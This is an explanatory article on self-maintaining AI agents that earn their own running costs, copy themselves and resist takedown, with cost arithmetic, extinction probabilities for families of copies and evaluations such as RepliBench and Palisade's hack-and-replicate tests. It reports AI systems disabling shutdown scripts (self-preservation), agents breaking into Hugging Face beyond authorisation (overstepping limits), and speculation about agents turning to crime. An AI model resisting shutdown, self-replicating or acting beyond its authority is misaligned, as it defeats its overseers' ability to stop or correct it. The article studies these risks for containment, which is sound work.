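# Self-maintaining AI agents on the internet: risks, containment and responsibility

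## What a self-maintaining AI agent is

A self-maintaining AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that obtains what it needs to keep running. It earns money or gets it some other way, pays for the computer it runs on, and keeps working without a person supplying or supervising it. More advanced versions would also copy themselves to new machines and revise their own methods. By contrast, for most AI agents that people use in 2026, a company runs the agent, a customer pays for it, and either can end the arrangement.

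Two groups came to the subject separately. In 2023, safety evaluators published tests of whether language models could obtain money and computers and copy themselves. From 2024 on, cryptocurrency developers gave agents their own wallets and had them trade. The two groups' vocabularies overlap but don't quite match, and some of the disagreement over whether such agents already exist is about what the terms mean.

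### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, in practice a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Running the model, known as inference, takes computing power, which costs money.

A model does nothing between one question and the next unless a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, keeps prompting it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scaffold. It sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the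 model for the next step. This growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory, and the agent can keep longer notes in files. Its tools are whatever the scaffold can operate, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The computer that runs the scaffold is called the host.

Engineers sometimes write this as "Agent = Model + Harness", where "harness" is another word for scaffold. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, think the harness affects an agent's behavior in use more than the model does. If so, someone can change how an agent behaves by spending a few hours rewriting the scaffold, without training anything.

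In a hypothetical case, a programmer builds an agent that transcribes recordings of interviews and meetings for pay. It answers messages on a freelance site and sends back the finished text. It uses an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on a server it rents from a hosting firm. Customers pay in cryptocurrency into a wallet controlled by a secret key, and anyone who has the key can spend the money. The agent and its operator, the programmer, both have the key.

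| Part | Who can cut it off in an ordinary hosted agent | Who can cut it off in the transcription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | The developer, who keeps the weights and can refuse access | Nobody from a distance; the agent has its own copy |
| Scaffold and memory | The company that sells the agent | Anyone who can log in to the server |
| Tools | The user, the selling company, or the outside service | The freelance site, the email provider and so on, each for its own service |
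| Host | The selling company or its cloud provider | The hosting firm |
| Money | The customer | Anyone with the wallet's key, by emptying it |

The middle column describes nearly the whole market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that almost all of them depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The three developers of these models could therefore stop most of the field by refusing access. Users have less consistent control. The index found a documented way to pause or stop a run for 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four that act without supervision. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent at once. Even without a stop button, the company can still close the account or shut down the server. The index also describes how control is split between the model's maker, the platform and the customer, none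 of whom sees the whole system. This split makes it harder to work out who is to blame but easier to stop an agent, since any one of them can usually do it alone.

### Four properties and four levels

The fullest definition so far is in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses that name for a system with four properties.

The first is operational independence, which means the agent does its tasks with no human overseeing them in real time. The transcription agent has this if it can take an order at three in the morning and deliver the text by four while its operator sleeps. Resource autonomy means the agent gets, manages and spends enough to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor, for example by paying its server rent from its wallet. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, which makes it hard in practice for any single party to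 shut it down. If the hosting firm closes the server, a copy at another firm carries on with the orders. Adaptive capability means it changes its own behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change. If the freelance site redesigns its upload page, the agent rewrites the part of its scaffold that uploads files.

Qu and colleagues arrange these as levels, each adding a property to the one before. The levels are useful because something different stops the agent at each one.

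1. At Level 1 the agent uses tools and works through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. The sponsor ends it by killing the process or revoking its passwords.
2. At Level 2 it controls funds and its expected income at least covers its costs. It still depends on one host or on an account tied to somebody's identity. The hosting firm can switch it off however full the wallet is.
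3. At Level 3 it sets up new copies and passes on its keys and memory, so the thing that lasts is a family of copies. To end the family, people have to remove copies faster than new ones start. There is also a slower way to lose a Level 3 agent. Its methods do not change, so a new identity check or a collapse in the price of transcription can ruin every copy together.
4. At Level 4 it also tests and installs changes to its own strategies and code, and no single organisation directs it any longer. What remains is its need for money and computing, and whatever a number of firms and governments can do in concert.

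An agent need not move up the ladder in order. It could learn to copy itself before it learns to earn; an agent that ran on stolen computers would have the third property with hardly any of the second. People could also disagree about how much difficulty the wording on persistence ("practically difficult") requires.

The term "self-sovereign agent" overlaps in much of its meaning with an older one, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). Kinniment and colleagues, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, introduced ARA to describe an agent's abilities to make money, turn it into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. They deliberately excluded the ability to escape from the developer, because somebody might leak or steal the weights. The agents they tested completed only the easiest of their tasks.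 An agent may have ARA abilities without ever using them, whereas a self-sovereign agent already uses them to keep itself running.

As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no complete example. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball says the best current models may well have all four capabilities already. Both can be true, because a capable model still has to be set up as a self-maintaining agent, whether deliberately or by accident.

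### Autonomous, persistent, self-maintaining, ownerless, rogue

Writers on the subject slide between these five words, and each can be true of an agent when the next is false.

An autonomous agent works without anyone directing each step. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is about as autonomous as commercial products get. Staufer and colleagues report that its users cannot easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. A persistent agent can survive the loss of any one host or provider. Comet is not persistent, because Perplexity runs it as a service and can withdraw it.

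A firm might run a customer-service agent on the servers of three cloud providers, with software that restarts it on another provider if one fails. That agent is persistent but not self-maintaining, because the firm pays all three bills, and if the firm stops paying, the agent stops everywhere.

In its first year, the transcription agent is self-maintaining because it pays its rent from its earnings. It still has an owner, the programmer, who knows the server password, has the wallet key, takes the surplus every Friday, and would receive the legal notice if a customer sued.

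An ownerless agent has no person who both controls it and can be found to answer for it. Morrison's (2026) proposal for an internet registry, *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, uses a narrower test, under which an agent is ownerless only if no human or organisation stands at the root of its chain of delegation. Hu and Rong's analysis shows why the test should be broader. They distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person, from what they call an incapacitation gap, where everyone knows who the person is but that person can no longer change the running system. Either gap is enough to make an agent ownerless. If the transcription agent's programmer dies and nobody else has the password or the key, the agent becomes ownerless, but it is not rogue, because it goes on typing up interviews as she told it to.

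A rogue agent acts against what its developer or operator authorised. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were clearly rogue. Yet as Ball points out, their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and they didn't try to copy themselves or find their own computing power. They had an owner throughout, and somebody could have stopped them by unplugging the machines.

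### Hard cases

A conventional worm, a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer without help, meets several parts of the definition. It needs no oversight and is very hard for one party to remove. On a generous reading it even has resource autonomy, since it runs on computing power that it takes from the machines' owners. It fails the definition because it does not adapt, or plan and decide. Qu and colleagues contrast their agents with traditional malware, which is typically static and built for one purpose. Once people patch the flaw that a worm exploits, the worm cannot search for another.

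A smart contract fails for nearly the opposite reason. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that no single party can alter or end such a contract, not even its author, unless the author wrote that power into it. Tornado Cash is the standard example. Its code kept running on the Ethereum blockchain after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison. But a smart contract follows fixed rules and plans nothing. It does not maintain itself, either, because the network keeps it available and its users pay a fee each time they call on it.

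Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" to mean that, in practice, no one can end a system single-handed, and they treat it as a feature of the infrastructure. The same agent has none of it on an ordinary cloud server and a good deal of it inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read) on a network of independently owned machines. They rate Spore.fun, a project whose agents issue their own tokens and spawn new agents, close to the maximum. They rate Truth Terminal, a chatbot that attracted a fortune in cryptocurrency, lower because the platform X could suspend its account. Qu and colleagues are less impressed by such projects, noting that most depend on one source of income, usually the launch of a novelty coin, and that a change in a platform's policy could end them. Both assessments look right to the extent that they measure different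 things, since an agent can be very hard to switch off and still be bad at earning money.

An operator may also forget her agent. Suppose the programmer takes a new job and never thinks about transcription again. If her credit card pays the server bill, she is still the agent's sponsor, so it is not self-maintaining and will stop when the card expires. If the wallet pays the bill, the agent is self-maintaining but still hers, because she could log in tomorrow and the freelance site has her name. It becomes ownerless if she then loses both the password and the key. The payments look the same before and after that loss, and Hu and Fangting (2026) observe in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, that nothing on a blockchain would mark the moment.

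The last case is an agent that funds itself but runs on a single firm's server. It is at Level 2, self-maintaining but not self-sovereign. One employee of the hosting firm can shut it down. But the money in its wallet survives, and a backup of the scaffold may too, in which case anyone with the backup and the key can restart the agent elsewhere. Hu and Fangting make a similar point about agents on blockchains, which they say can "only go bankrupt", because an agent that runs out of funds stays frozen until someone tops up its wallet.

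### Why a long-running goal is enough

A self-maintaining agent doesn't need to be conscious or wish to survive. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not self-conscious and that they follow instructions. In their account, the developer sets the top-level goal, which may simply be to stay in operation or to keep earning. In the simplest version, a line of code in the scaffold pays the server rent each month, with no reasoning involved.

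An agent may try to stay on even if its instructions never mention doing so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. The program can't play when it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to stay on.

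The transcription agent is instructed to transcribe ten hours of audio a day for a year, or 3,650 hours in total. If someone switches it off on day 100, it will have transcribed only 1,000. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that when a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, it follows logically that an early shutdown reduces how much of the goal the agent achieves, whatever the goal is. Money helps the agent for the same reason, since a month's rent in its wallet lets it transcribe about 300 more hours. Copies help too, because damage is usually local, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out, and a second copy in another place protects against the loss of the first. The agent has these reasons to keep itself running because its goal takes a year, whereas an agent with one file to transcribe has no such reason once it has delivered the file.

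Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part of Omohundro's argument about resources into a mathematical model. Their agent faces a world divided into regions, puts a value on the final state of each, and picks the feasible plan with the highest total value. Which plans are feasible depends on the agent's resources. Extra resources can only add to the list of plans, so they never make the best one worse, and they improve it whenever it includes a step that the agent otherwise lacked the resources to take. Such an agent will therefore tend to take resources even from regions whose final state doesn't affect its total, provided that it gains at least as many resources as it uses to take them. They concede that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's reasoning. The premise is doubtful, however, because a language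 model does not work by comparing every feasible plan and always taking the best.

Philosophers have questioned the inference that an agent will do something because it has a reason to. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what rationality alone would favour if an agent's desires were random. He finds only biases, which make some choices more likely but not certain, such as those that leave less to chance or keep more options open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that agents have sets of goals, and what serves one goal may not serve the set. Suppose the programmer's instructions also include stopping when she says so. Staying on then serves the first instruction but defeats the second, and no general argument can settle which the agent will follow without knowing how much weight it gives each. These objections weaken the claim that most capable agents would resist shutdown,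 but a long-running goal still gives an agent a reason to keep money and copies of itself, which something else has to outweigh.

Experiments on real models fit that narrower reading fairly well. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which Palisade Research gave models mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. With that instruction, the figure fell to 7. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. An explicit instruction can therefore override the task, and training evidently matters, but neither is dependable. In a later round with stronger wording, xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 per cent of runs. The researchers built these situations to provoke the behaviour, and Chin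 finds no evidence in them of a survival instinct; the models had a task to finish, and the script would have stopped them from finishing it.

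## Whether an agent can earn its running costs

An agent with a reason to stay on still has to pay for staying on. Qu and colleagues write this requirement, the threshold for their Level 2, as an inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, an agent funds itself if

**expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries**

Inference covers either a developer's charge for each call to the model or the cost of renting processors. Tools are the outside services the agent pays to use. Hosting covers the server and storage, and transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts. Revenue is "expected" because it's an average over good and bad periods, so an agent can meet the condition and still run out of money in a bad period.

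### The sum for the transcription agent

Suppose the transcription agent pays $5 a day for its server and subscriptions, whether or not any work comes in. It attempts ten jobs a day, and each attempt costs $2 in processor time and payment fees. Customers pay $20 for a transcript only if they accept it.

The agent spends 5 + (10 × 2) = $25 a day. If customers accept a share *p* of its attempts, it takes in 10 × 20 × *p*, or 200*p* dollars. It therefore breaks even when customers accept 12.5% of its attempts, which is five jobs every four days. At that rate, $17.50 of the daily $25 is spent on work that nobody buys.

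| Change to the starting case | Share of attempts that customers must accept |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| An attempt costs $1 instead of $2 | 7.5% |
| An attempt costs nothing | 2.5% |
| The fee falls from $20 to $10 | 25% |
| An attempt costs $1 and the fee falls to $10 | 15% |
| The fee falls to $2.50 | 100% |
| Only two jobs a day come in | 22.5% |

If inference costs and fees both halve, the agent is worse off because its fixed cost of $5 a day stays the same. Below a fee of $2.50, it loses money even if every customer is satisfied.

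The 12.5% figure also understates the success rate an agent needs. A freelancer who botches seven jobs in eight will collect terrible reviews, and the site may well ban the account long before the agent runs out of money. If each job succeeds or fails independently, an agent at exactly 12.5% also has about a one in four chance of selling nothing on a given day. Because it only breaks even on average and has limited money, it will go broke if it keeps working long enough. To last, it needs a surplus or a reserve, so Qu and colleagues have their agent hold money back for bad spells.

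The cost of an attempt varies widely. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Fable model by a fifth, from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input and from $50 to $40 per million of output, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A 20% cut in the cost of an attempt would lower the transcription agent's threshold to 10.5%. But *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives the new model's average cost on one set of benchmark tasks as $26.54 per task, with 45 minutes of work. At that price, an agent can't cover its costs with $20 jobs. Qu and colleagues cite much lower reported running costs for MiniMax M2.5, about a dollar an hour. To break even, an agent has to find the cheapest model whose work customers will accept.

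### Freelance work

The closest thing to a measured acceptance rate is the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and was worth $200; the mean value was $632.60. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is judged acceptable.

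When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) launched the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest score is 41.3%, for Fable 5.2 in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

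An agent that sold this kind of work would be far above the transcription agent's 12.5%, but the attempts cost much more than $2. At launch the testers allowed up to $30 of computing per project, and by July they allowed $150 for Fable 5. Dividing the allowance by the acceptance rate gives a ceiling on the cost of one accepted project, which was $1,200 at launch and about $950 in July. The ceiling fell by only a fifth even though the acceptance rate rose sixfold. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 allowance, its ceiling would be about $363, which is well below the mean project's value and well above the median's. Actual spending was lower because many attempts stopped short of the limit. The strongest agents are therefore probably near break-even on this work at human prices.

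An agent could also do better than its average by choosing its jobs. The early successes Scale Labs describes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, including sound effects, logos and report writing, and a freelancer can bid only on those.

However, the index leaves out much of what a freelancer does. People had already found the clients and written down what the clients wanted, and the testers excluded any project that needed direct contact with a client. They also gave the July agents a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in such benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole profession's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2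 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

An agent with no supervisor may not know when its work is bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judgments of earlier models' work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The automated judge is weak at opening such files in the right software and checking them. An agent freelancing without an owner would have the same weakness, and would learn of its mistakes when clients asked for refunds.

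### Shops, trading and a windfall

Tests on freelance work show whether an agent can do a job. Running a business also means buying stock, setting prices and keeping track of money for months, and agents have been erratic at this.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the testing firm Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The models ordered stock by email and set the prices, with no human help during a run. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that failed. In one, the agent wrongly treated its business as closed and the continuing $2 fee as fraud, which it tried to report to the FBI.

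Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. People did the physical work, such as restocking. The agent chose the products and prices, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, with newer models and stricter purchasing procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money. These models are now old, but later ones may still lose money in the same way. The shop's customers were colleagues having fun, whereas an unsupervised agent on the open internet would meet people who were trying to rob it.

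An agent that trades doesn't need customers. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for a little over two weeks. The company also supplied the market data and the connection to the exchange, and the models decided what to buy and sell. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost heavily, GPT-5 more than 60%, and the six together lost over a quarter of the money. Two weeks of trading with borrowed money is too little to tell skill from luck, so the winners' results aren't evidence that an agent could earn an income this way. The losses matter more than the gains for an agent that pays its running costs from the same money, because it stops running when the money is gone.

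The largest sum associated with an AI agent came from cryptocurrency that people sent it, not from any of these activities. The researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024 and connected it to an account on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts. That October, a stranger launched a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a theme in the bot's posts. The bot promoted GOAT, and people sent the bot coins. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion, which made the bot's wallet worth more than $1 million on paper. The coin lost most of its value within a year.

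Truth Terminal relied on people throughout. Ayrey approved its posts and looked after its wallet, a stranger issued the coin, and the buyers were speculating on the joke. Truth Terminal is good evidence that an agent can attract money, perhaps by being strange and famous, but it gives little reason to think another agent could soon do the same.

### Agents meant to pay their own way

Several people have since tried to build agents that support themselves. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate, an agent could cover its running costs if each post costs less than ten cents to write and the site that pays for them doesn't change its rules.

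A post on Indie Hackers, a forum for people with small online businesses, describes an agent called Earendel whose owner gave it $50 and told it to buy its own computer. The agent wrote and packaged collections of prompts for other AI systems, and made $880.30 from 26 sales in a week in February 2026. The owner ordered the computer and streamed its unboxing live. Sales totaled little more than $25 until the sixth day, when four buyers who had never paid more than $20 before paid between $50 and $150 each. Some of them may have been paying for the story. Either way, one good week does not show whether an agent can keep earning enough to cover its running costs.

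The most ambitious project is Automaton. Its developer, Conway Research, includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing" in its definition of the program. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes the design. The agent creates its own Ethereum wallet, gets its own access to models, looks for paid work and can rewrite its own code. As its balance falls, it passes through "survival tiers", and if it succeeds, it can start child agents. Its creator keeps the right to audit it, and three fixed laws require it to do no harm, earn honestly and be wary of strangers.

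Its creator, Sigil Wen, gave an interview in February 2026, which TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises. According to the summary, thousands of the agents were already running, competing for income on prediction markets and by selling software, and draining $1,000 of server credit within minutes. At that rate, Earendel's whole week of sales would also have run out within minutes. The number of agents and the speed of their spending are not evidence of earnings, and an agent that runs on credit still depends on whoever provides it. Wen has also bought servers for the agents to run on. Until somebody publishes accounts that set an Automaton's income against its full costs, it is reasonable to conclude that Conway Research has given its agents a wallet and a reason to earn, but has not yet shown that they can support themselves.

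Published accounts of that kind are rare. Qu and colleagues complain that the field lacks thorough benchmarks measuring revenue and running costs together, so an agent can look successful on a task while losing money on it.

### Competition, subsistence and crime

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that honest work would pay agents very little if models improved until earning was easy. He expects some agents to take gig work on sites such as Upwork, and competition to push the price down until the work pays only "subsistence", enough to keep an agent running.

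Competition between agents can push fees down until they barely cover costs. If many agents have the same costs as the transcription agent, and customers accept half of what they attempt, each sells five transcripts a day and spends $25, so any fee above $5 leaves a profit. An agent short of orders will offer $15 rather than sit idle, another will offer $10, and so on until the fee is near $5. The fee can fall further for a while, because an agent that has already paid its rent loses nothing by taking work that covers only the cost of the attempts, which is $4 per accepted transcript. Human wages don't usually collapse like this, partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up, while a new agent can be started as quickly as any other program if a processor is free to run it.

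The agent's competitors can also include ordinary AI services. A customer who already subscribes to one can upload the recording there, so the agent can charge only for whatever it adds.

The market for human freelancers shows signs of this pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, the hourly rate became a better one, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. An agent with no work history might therefore get hired more easily but struggle to get paid well. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for projects that involve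 AI, so prices may hold up where the work is new.

Ball then argues that agents, like people, would prefer higher-margin work, and that crime sometimes offers higher margins. His examples are theft, and extortion using secrets that agents find by searching through people's data. He guesses that many self-sovereign agents would commit or assist crimes, but he is very unsure how many such agents there would be or how much of their business would be honest, since both depend on the laws and institutions that people build.

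Thin margins could lead an agent to crime only if it is looking for other ways to earn money. The transcription agent is instructed to transcribe, so if the fee falls to $4 it may run out of money. An agent instructed to survive by whatever work it can find might turn to crime instead, and COAI Research makes this criticism of Automaton. An agent in Automaton's "critical" tier has a strong incentive to interpret the law about honest work generously, and it decides for itself what counts as honest. COAI Research's argument rests on incentives. It does not report a case of an Automaton turning to crime, and it thinks that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

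Competition would also make crime less profitable. If a thousand agents can run the same fraud, potential victims learn to recognise it and stolen data sells for less. Criminals also risk losing accounts or having their money frozen, which a transcriber doesn't. Crime would therefore attract mainly agents that are better at it than their rivals or early to a new method. There are probably some agents like this, but fewer than Ball's argument might suggest.

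### How little is enough

Self-maintaining agents could still survive on low earnings, because they only need to cover their running costs. Owners close a business that never makes a profit, but an agent with no owners to pay can run at zero profit indefinitely, as long as it has a reserve for weeks when it earns less than it spends. Low earnings limit how fast such agents could multiply more than they limit whether one could last.

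The income also does not have to be steady. An agent can stop attempting jobs when the price is bad, and the transcription agent then costs only its fixed $5 a day. Earendel's $880 would cover that for almost six months. Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal would cover it for 27 years, or pay for more than five years of full-time work with no sales. One lucky coin or generous donor could therefore take the place of regular earnings. If enough agents try, as in experiments such as Spore.fun, a few might get lucky even if the typical agent fails.

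An agent might also avoid its running costs by using computers it has broken into or someone else's cloud account. The victim then pays for the inference and hosting, which leaves little for the agent's own revenue to cover. This is the most serious gap in any reassurance based on earnings, because the agent needs to be skilled at breaking in rather than at business, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had plenty of skill at breaking in. Stealing computing still takes effort, however. Strong models need powerful processors, whose owners tend to notice when something else is using them. Each time an owner throws the agent out, it has to find another machine and get itself running there.

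## Whether an agent can copy itself and keep running

How hard it is for an agent to set itself up on another machine depends mostly on what it has to copy. The agent's scaffold and notes are tiny. The model weights are enormous, but not every agent has to copy them.

### Three ways to copy an agent

An agent can move its own weights to another computer, but it needs read access to them, a connection that can carry them, and enough memory on the other computer to run them. All of this is hard for a company's best model. The weights sit on the developer's guarded computers, and *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have over 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Models of that size run only in data centres.

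Open-weight models can be large too. The forum post *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* gives instructions for running GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even compressed, the model fills about 365 gigabytes and needs four linked machines. Copying it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take about eight hours. Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

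An agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself without transferring the weights, because it can download them again. The transcription agent would rent a second server, install its scaffold there, download the model from the same public site, and pass on its notes and the key to its wallet. Nobody has to steal or leak anything. Removing the model from the public site would slow the agent down, but probably not for long, since many people have copies and can post them again. The main obstacle is hardware. Most inference runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and without one a large model runs very slowly or not at all.

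The third way is to copy only the scaffold and rent a model from a provider. The post *Personality Self-Replicators* calls attention to this possibility. Its main example is OpenClaw, a framework for agents that keep their instructions, memory and "personality" in small text files. These files total about 50 kilobytes, one seven-millionth the size of the compressed GLM-5.2. Almost any server can run the scaffold. But the copy must pay for an account with a provider, and the provider can close it. If the agent switches to another provider, it has a different model but the same goal, memories and wallet. Whether it still counts as the same agent makes little difference to anyone trying to stop it.

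Moltbunker, a project also discussed in the post, promised such agents a place to host and copy themselves. It looked like a cryptocurrency scam, but according to the post, a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

### New copies against takedowns

A family of copies lasts only if new copies start faster than old ones stop. An old copy may stop because a hosting firm closes its server, a provider bans its account, or it runs out of money. All of these count as takedowns here.

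Suppose each copy of the transcription agent starts an average of 0.10 new copies a day, or one every ten days, and takedowns remove about 8% of copies a day. A copy then lasts 12.5 days on average and starts 1.25 others in that time. The number of copies grows by about 2% a day, so it doubles in (ln 2) / 0.02, or about 35 days. If takedowns rose to about 12% a day, the number would halve about every 35 days instead.

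That growth is an average, and a small family can die out through bad luck. The simplest way to work out the risk is a birth-death model, which assumes that every copy has the same fixed rates and that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. Start with one copy, and let *q* be the probability that its line eventually dies out. The first event is either a takedown, with probability 0.08/0.18 = 4/9, or a new copy, with probability 5/9. A takedown ends the line. A new copy makes two lines, and both must die out, which has probability *q*². So

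***q* = 4/9 + (5/9)*q*²**

The solutions are 0.8 and 1, and the smaller one is correct when copies start faster than they stop. A line that starts from one copy therefore has an 80% chance of dying out. Average family size still grows because the few lines that survive become very large. A family that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten lines fail, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

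The table keeps new copies at 0.10 a day and varies the takedown rate.

| Copies at the start | Chance of dying out with 0.05 takedowns a day (doubles in 14 days) | With 0.08 (doubles in 35 days) | With 0.095 (doubles in 139 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% | 36% |

Early takedowns are therefore far more effective than late ones. In the middle column, removing nine of the first ten copies raises the chance that the family dies out from 11% to 80%. Removing nine copies from a family of a thousand barely changes that chance.

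The weakest assumption here is that copies fail independently. Copies that share their methods, model or provider can all fail together, so the real risk of dying out is higher than the table suggests, especially for agents that copy only their scaffold and all rent from the same company. On the other hand, an agent could respond to losses by copying itself faster, which a calculation with fixed rates leaves out.

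An agent also faces fewer takedowns if fewer people want it gone. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so people might welcome most self-replicating agents. Few people would have a reason to report a transcription agent with satisfied customers, for example.

### The early tests

Evaluators have mostly measured whether agents can make copies, which is easier to test than how long the copies last.

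In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to replication, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. Two years later, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, which divides the problem into 86 smaller tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. An agent that fails at the whole process may still manage most of the parts, and RepliBench was meant to identify which ones it can't do.

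Of the five models Black and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. On 15 of the 20 task families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The models could rent cloud computers, for example, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would reliably stay running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

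In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could already replicate themselves, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. But the Fudan agents had access to their model's files on a computer the researchers supplied, and they succeeded if they got a second, separate copy running. They didn't have to rent a computer, prove an identity or break into anything. The two results are compatible because the Fudan agents could skip the steps that gave the RepliBench models the most trouble.

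*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed self-replication as one of five severe risks, alongside hacking and strategic deception. It added a scenario in which the agent is short of resources, which is closer to the situation of an agent on a cheap rented server than a test that provides everything the agent needs.

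### Breaking in and copying

By May 2026, agents could break into a computer and copy themselves onto it in one continuous process. Palisade Research tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, using computers with planted weaknesses. The agent had to find the weakness, gain access, and install a working model along with a copy of its scaffold and instructions.

Scores ranged from about 6% to 81% among models released within about a year of each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33%. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, also scored 33%, using a single data-centre GPU. An older and larger Qwen model scored only 6–19%.

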